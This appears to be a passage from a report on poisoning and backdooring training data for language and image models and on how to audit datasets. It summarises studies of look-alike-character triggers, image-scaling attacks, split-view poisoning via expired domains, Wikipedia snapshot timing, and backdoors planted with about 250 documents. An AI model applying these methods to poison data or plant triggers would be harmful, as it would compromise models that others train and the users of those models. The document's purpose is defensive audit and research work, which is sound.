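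*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find these under-trained tokens. The title refers to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a well-known example from GPT-2's vocabulary. A model stores a list of numbers for each token and adjusts it during training. In many models, the input numbers for a token that never appears stay near their small starting values or shrink toward zero, which makes the token easy to spot. Land and Bartolo shortlisted the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%.

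They checked the method on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that the numbers closely tracked how often each token appeared in the data. Their results also show what happens when a model borrows another model's tokenizer. All the models in this table have about 50,000 tokens:

| Model | Tokenizer | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 |
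| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from the model's training data | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

In the models tested, tokens that appeared untrained typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. In GPT-2, even the tab character appeared untrained, which the researchers take as a sign that the training text may have been normalized differently from later inputs.

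Researchers are still working on repairs for under-trained tokens. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens while leaving the model unchanged. An under-trained token can arise without an attacker, and a curator who reads the training text won't notice it because the text contains too few examples of it.

### Backdoors with look-alike letters

Researchers have also used unusual characters as backdoor triggers. *BadNL* (2020) included invisible characters among several kinds of trigger. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), Li, Liu and colleagues replaced a few letters in some training examples with look-alikes and paired those examples with outputs of their choice. They then fine-tuned existing models on the altered and unaltered examples together.

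| Task | Altered training examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying comments as toxic or harmless | 0.3% (87) | 97.91% |
| Translating English into French | 0.05% (about 20,000) | Nearly 100% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.03% (27) | Over 90% |

The models still did about as well as before on ordinary text. The percentages make the translation attack look smaller than it was, because the training set contained more than 40 million sentence pairs. The trigger's position also mattered in translation. A model that had learned to react to three altered letters at the start of a sentence reacted 99.8% of the time when they appeared there, but only 5.7% of the time when they appeared at the end.

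The look-alike characters hid the trigger but not the attacker's output. In the translation data, each altered English sentence was paired with a French translation that began with an extra sentence about an election. A reviewer who compared the two would notice the addition, just as they would notice a picture of a ship labeled "frog". The comment classifier's training data likewise contained toxic comments labeled harmless.

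The trigger was also fairly easy to detect or undo. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a spelling check can easily find the altered words, though it may also remove legitimate mathematical symbols. In their published translation example, the replacements were mathematical versions of ordinary letters. Compatibility normalization would have changed these back, but it would not have changed Cyrillic replacements.

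Tokenizers have changed since then too. The attack relied on a special marker that the model received for text its tokenizer didn't recognize, which provided a strong, consistent signal. According to Land and Bartolo, the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral tokenizers include a token for every byte, so they can represent any character without such a marker. The experiment with invisible marks suggests that a model can still learn to react to an unusual series of tokens, but we can't assume that the success rates from 2021 apply to newer models.

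### How strong is this evidence compared with that for images?

Hiding content in text is in some ways easier than hiding it in images. An altered image may show specks, but an invisible character can't be seen in most fonts, and the attacker doesn't have to guess an input size. The evidence that hidden characters survive real preprocessing is also better, because Li, Eichler and colleagues ran their marks through the cleaning steps of six well-known datasets.

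The evidence on poisoning is weaker. With images, researchers have hidden a complete poisoned example behind an innocent-looking picture with a correct label, then trained a model on it. The look-alike backdoors concealed only the trigger. A PDF whose stored text differs from its displayed text could in principle conceal the whole example, but neither Markwood and colleagues nor Liu and Ming trained a model on such files. They tested services that read them.

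## How should the training data of large models be audited?

An audit is more practical and useful when it starts with the pipeline rather than the files, because a large dataset has billions of files and nearly all are harmless. The auditor can look for steps where the model could receive something different from what a curator checked. For images, this requires knowing the size at which the pipeline stores them, the algorithm that shrinks them, and the size the model accepts.

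### Where an image pipeline is exposed

With its default settings, the download tool img2dataset gives attackers little opportunity for a scaling attack, because it makes its 256-pixel copies with area scaling. A model that takes images 224 pixels on a side then shrinks the stored copy by a ratio of 256 ÷ 224, or about 1.14. In the demonstration with the hidden cat, the cat was already visible at a ratio of 1.3. An attacker therefore has almost no way to hide an image using the second resize, even if the training software doesn't smooth the image.

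Image-scaling attacks are easier to hide when pictures are stored at a much larger size than the model uses. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes a pool of 12.8 billion captioned pictures for comparing filtering methods. The team limited the longest side of each picture to 512 pixels to save storage, and the models trained on the pool accept pictures 224 pixels on a side. A 512-pixel square picture therefore shrinks by a factor of about 2.3. At that ratio, nearest-neighbor scaling uses at most 19% of the pixels, and bilinear scaling with a fixed window uses at most 77%.

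Most of this protection disappears if a user turns resizing off. The img2dataset page on PyPI lists one setting that skips the resize but still re-encodes each picture by default. Another setting keeps every file as downloaded, without checking that it is a valid image. The training software then does all the downscaling with its own algorithm, which may not smooth the image. Bilinear scaling with a fixed window, for example, uses at most 4% of the pixels when it shrinks an image by a factor of 10 in each dimension.

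Users can also leave resizing on but choose a weaker algorithm. An auditor therefore has to check the settings, because the tool's name alone doesn't show which algorithm was used.

Keeping the original images is useful because most detectors need them, but it takes more storage. PyPI's figures imply about 130 kilobytes for an average download and 30 kilobytes for a 256-pixel JPEG, so a billion images would take up about 130 terabytes as originals and 30 terabytes as small copies.

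A model that accepts pictures near their full resolution leaves little room for a scaling attack, because the pictures are barely resized. Some of these models also receive a thumbnail of the whole picture, so an auditor still has to check the thumbnail. Transparency, orientation tags and differences between decoders matter at any resolution.

Auditors can use picture size to decide where to look first. In the viewing test, people missed most altered pictures only when each side was more than 5 times the model's input size, or about 1,120 pixels for a 224-pixel model. Of the 413 million pictures counted in *LAION-400M* (2021), 67 million are at least 512 pixels on both sides, and only 9.6 million, or 2.3%, are at least 1,024. The most exposed pictures are therefore a small part of the collection. That doesn't make the collection safe, because attackers choose the size of their own pictures.

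### Whether filters ran before or after resizing

A filter's score applies to the copy the filter received. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains that CLIP's caption score is the main filter for both LAION and DataComp. But the two projects applied it at different stages.

LAION filtered LAION-400M by running CLIP on the raw downloads, before the images were resized for training. In its announcement of the dataset, LAION says that it recorded each picture's size as CLIP processed it and had reduced only pictures larger than 4K. CLIP's software therefore started from nearly full-size files and shrank them itself. People who train on the collection usually get a different copy from the one CLIP filtered, because img2dataset resizes the images to 256 pixels.

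To build LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues ran the caption filter on raw downloads. They later downloaded the selected pictures again with img2dataset, ran a larger version of CLIP on them, and used the results to tag pornographic and watermarked pictures. The caption scores and the safety tags therefore describe two different downloads, the second of which had probably been resized. In describing the caption filter, the team doesn't name the algorithm that shrank the pictures for it.

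For DataComp, Gadre and colleagues shrank pictures to the 512-pixel limit as they downloaded them, before calculating CLIP scores, removing unsafe content and searching for faces. This order helps security because, if the first resize reveals a hidden picture, CLIP scores the revealed picture, which may not match the caption. In LAION's order, CLIP and the trained model receive copies that different software made from the same original, so the picture may change in one copy but not the other.

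Both projects publish only links, and users download the pictures again, so neither project's filter examined the exact files that users train on. DataComp's download settings also blur faces automatically, so the training copies deliberately differ from the filtered ones. In one comparison, the blurring lowered a model's accuracy on ImageNet from 28.7% to 28.2%. An auditor who compares the two copies has to allow for such changes.

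### When a file changes after inspection

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how a dataset can change between a curator's download and a user's. Some websites in a dataset's list of links close, and their domains expire. Anyone can then buy one of these domains and choose which pictures future users download from it. The captions stay the same because they are part of the published list.

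The team calls this split-view poisoning. As with a scaling attack, the model trains on a different picture from the one the curator checked, but here the picture was replaced after the check. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about preprocessing.

In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying $60 worth of expired web addresses. To check whether people still downloaded such datasets, researchers bought a few expired addresses from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. About 77% of the traffic carried an identifier that matches the one built into the download tool img2dataset. The researchers poisoned none of these downloads, because their server returned an error message instead of a picture.

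"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on the result. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify a particular picture succeeded 60% of the time, and those meant to make a safety filter wrongly flag a particular picture succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks by searching for web addresses whose owner and pictures had both changed. In CC3M, an older collection, the only match was a reseller that showed advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 175 million pictures had changed in some way since the original release. The team checked a sample of a few thousand addresses and found nothing malicious. This result is reassuring about the period up to August 2022 but doesn't cover the years since.

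Text collections have a similar weakness. Many include Wikipedia, where volunteers usually repair vandalized articles within minutes. But training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article shortly before the software reached it, and the malicious edit would remain in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removed it from the site.

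The team estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia this way, but expected limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Holding each snapshot for a day and then applying corrections from trusted moderators would help, because volunteers make about 90% of their reversals within a day of the edit and only 50% within five minutes.

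### How much a hash can prove

The main defense against changed downloads is to publish a hash of each original file, so that users can reject anything that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, maintainers added image hashes to six datasets, including LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added an option to check these hashes in img2dataset, a download tool. It hashes every download by default, but compares the result with the published hash only if the user turns the check on.

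Requiring every file to match its original hash discards many harmless files. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, and even a tiny change gives a completely different hash. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes because it describes roughly what a picture looks like. But an attacker can design a picture to match one, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a real defense.

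An auditor also has to find out what a hash covers. LAION-5B was first released with hashes of the links and captions, but not of the pictures. Hashes that a maintainer adds later may come from a later download. LAION didn't save the raw files that its caption filter examined, so its later hashes can't prove that a picture is the one CLIP scored. Gadre and colleagues released hashes with the DataComp pool from the start.

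### How few altered examples are enough

Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

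The team trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The team wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared, and then to produce gibberish.

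Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, and none learned it from 100, so the extra clean text used to train the larger models did little to weaken the attack. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

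The largest model in the main experiment had 13 billion parameters, so these results don't show that 250 web pages can compromise any language model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. The team didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

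The team also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get them past the filters, which might remove documents that end in hundreds of tokens of gibberish. Anthropic considers access to the data, rather than the number of documents, the main obstacle for attackers.

None of the poisoned documents relied on preprocessing. The study matters for an audit because it shows how few altered files may be enough, which limits what an auditor can learn from a random sample. If a share p of the files is altered and an auditor inspects n files at random, then:

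chance of including at least one altered file = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned item, a random sample must contain about 3 ÷ p items, where p is the fraction of the data that is poisoned and is small. The filtered and deduplicated web text for Olmo 3 contained 9.7 billion documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, an auditor would need to inspect about 116 million. If 1,000 pictures among 400 million were altered, the auditor would need to inspect about 1.2 million. One person who spent a second on each picture would need about 42 eight-hour days, and might still not recognize an altered one.

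Random samples are much better at finding faults in the pipeline than at finding rare altered files. If a wrong setting spoils 1% of the files, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. It therefore makes sense to check the software with random samples and to look for rare altered files with automated tests.

### What an audit would check

The checks below are inferences from the published experiments. No published study appears to have tested them together on a large dataset.

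An auditor can save and inspect the data the model receives after the last resize or tokenization. This would reveal a hidden picture, a trigger square, a transparent image that has turned into a different image, or a page of scrambled text.

An auditor who inspects the model input by eye would miss alterations that look normal there, such as the coarse patterns in the *CAA* attack, and could easily miss a dog faintly blended into another image. An ordinary text display would also hide a Cyrillic а, because it looks like a Latin a. Inspecting pictures one at a time would miss the malicious selection in the AugMix attack.

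A sample takes little storage. Saving a billion 256-pixel pictures takes about 30 terabytes as JPEGs, but JPEG compression changes the pixel values. Exact copies in PNG format would take about 98 terabytes. Training software that crops or recolors pictures at random makes a new version each time it uses a picture, so recording the random choices and recreating selected versions later takes less storage than saving every version.

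Auditors should examine the original image alongside the model input, because the input alone may not show that anyone tampered with the file, especially if area scaling has made the attack harmless. Detectors that examine the full-size image can find evidence of tampering, but they miss many small triggers and raise too many false alarms to run on the whole dataset.

Checking only the largest pictures would reduce the number of false positives. In LAION-400M, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 4.1 million clean pictures if it checked them all, but about 96,000 if it checked only those at least 1,024 pixels on both sides. It would miss attacks in smaller pictures, but content is harder to hide in those. img2dataset records the original dimensions of every picture, so an auditor can identify which pictures were originally large even after the tool has discarded the full-size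 files.

It would be better to run the comparison during the download, while the originals are still available, because an auditor who returns to the links later may get different files. One computer running img2dataset handles about 1,350 pictures a second. At the speeds reported for *Decamouflage*, the fastest test would need about four more computers to keep up, and the slowest about 235.

For PDFs, the equivalent check is to compare the extracted text with text recognized from an image of the page. This would find fonts that display the wrong letters and white text on a white background. Recognition errors would produce many harmless differences, so the check suits a sample or a set of suspicious files better than a whole collection.

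**Versions and settings.** A team can record the exact version of every library and use that version throughout the project. The record should include the scaling algorithm, whether smoothing is on, every intermediate size, the background color for transparent pictures, the text extractor, the form of Unicode normalization and the tokenizer. It should also give the order of the steps, since the same resize and crop can produce a different result if their order is reversed.

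Such a record shows which attacks were possible, though it doesn't detect them. It also prevents accidents, such as losing smoothing when a programmer switches to a faster library, and it is the only way to reproduce the model input later. It takes almost no computing power, but someone has to keep it up to date and decide when to accept security updates.

A team can pin a malicious version of preprocessing code as easily as a safe one, so pinning doesn't make the code trustworthy. Rance and colleagues' advice on checking outside augmentation libraries also makes sense for other preprocessing code. This review takes skilled people, so it is probably the most expensive part of the check.

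Auditors can use hashes recorded before preprocessing and after each step. A hash of the original file shows whether a later download is the same. A hash recorded after each step shows whether someone replaced the stored copy between resizing and training, or whether two runs of the pipeline gave different results. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for a billion files take up 32 gigabytes per step.

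Hashes can't reveal an alteration made before the first hash. An image prepared for a scaling attack has a valid hash, and so does the shrunken copy that shows the hidden content. Hashes of decoded pixels are also reliable only if the software versions are the same.

The main difficulty is deciding what to do about files that no longer match. A team that rejected every mismatch in CC3M would have lost 62% of the pictures that were still online. That may be acceptable for a dataset with plenty of spare data. A team that needs those files could accept the changed versions but rerun all the filters on them, so that the filters are at least applied to the version the model will train on.

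An auditor can process a sample of the training files with an independent decoder, text extractor or document viewer and look for large differences from the original output. This would find dropped alpha values, ignored orientation tags and PDFs whose stored text doesn't match the page, whether the cause is malicious or accidental.

The second program has to work differently from the first. Two libraries that both drop alpha values will produce the same image, but not the one people see. A scaling attack will also give the same result in both programs if they use the same scaling algorithm. One of the programs should therefore produce the image a person would see in an ordinary viewer.

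Web extractors disagree so often, even without an attack, that comparing their output page by page would produce a huge number of false alarms. Auditors of text may learn more by looking for specific differences, such as a sentence that appears in the extracted text but not on the rendered page. Checking a sample of a few hundred files takes little work and should reveal common faults, though not rare attacks.

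A team with a limited budget should probably start by checking the settings and a sample of the model input. These checks take little work and address accidents as well as attacks. Checking the hashes of the original files comes next, because the download tool already calculates them. Comparing originals with shrunken copies takes more work, and is worthwhile mainly when a pipeline shrinks large pictures without smoothing or when contributors expect a person to review their files.

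### What outsiders can check

Outside auditors can find problems in an open dataset that its creators missed. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory was able to audit LAION-5B because its links were public, and in December 2023 he reported that some of them led to illegal content. LAION says it had tried to filter out such material before release, and that it withdrew the dataset for revision after the report.

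Even with public links, an outsider can't reconstruct exactly what a model trained on. Gadre and colleagues tried to download about 40 billion pictures for DataComp and got 16.8 billion pairs of pictures and captions. *OBELICS* (2023), which describes a collection of web pages with their pictures, reports that 55% of 3.6 billion links downloaded successfully. An auditor who repeats such a download later will get a different selection, and some of the files may have changed.

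Documentation can also leave out the preprocessing steps that matter for these attacks. LAION-5B comes with a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made. The answer to its question about preprocessing, cleaning and labeling begins, "No preprocessing or labelling is done." That is a fair description of the published links and captions, but the caption filter had to shrink pictures before scoring them, and the datasheet doesn't explain how. A question about what each filter received as input would have filled this gap.

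Outsiders can check much less when a developer keeps the dataset private. Schuhmann and colleagues note that OpenAI released its CLIP models but not the 400 million captioned pictures used to train them, and that later projects at other companies often released neither data nor models. In its article on the poisoning study, Anthropic says that models like Claude train on public text from across the internet, including personal websites and blog posts. An outsider can learn from this where some of the data comes from, but not which extractor processed it or what the filters examined.

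A developer could allow an audit without publishing the whole dataset by giving an auditor the preprocessing settings, the hashes, and a sample of model inputs with their original files. The auditor would have to choose the sample, because otherwise the developer could leave out anything embarrassing. The auditor could then process the originals again with the same software versions and check that the results match the model inputs.

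Carlini and colleagues propose a public record of the links, captions and hashes that a dataset's maintainers distribute, modeled on the public logs that help browsers detect fraudulent website certificates. The record would make it harder for a compromised maintainer to give different users different data, and would help people find and remove bad entries. To let outsiders work out what a model received, it would also have to include the preprocessing settings.
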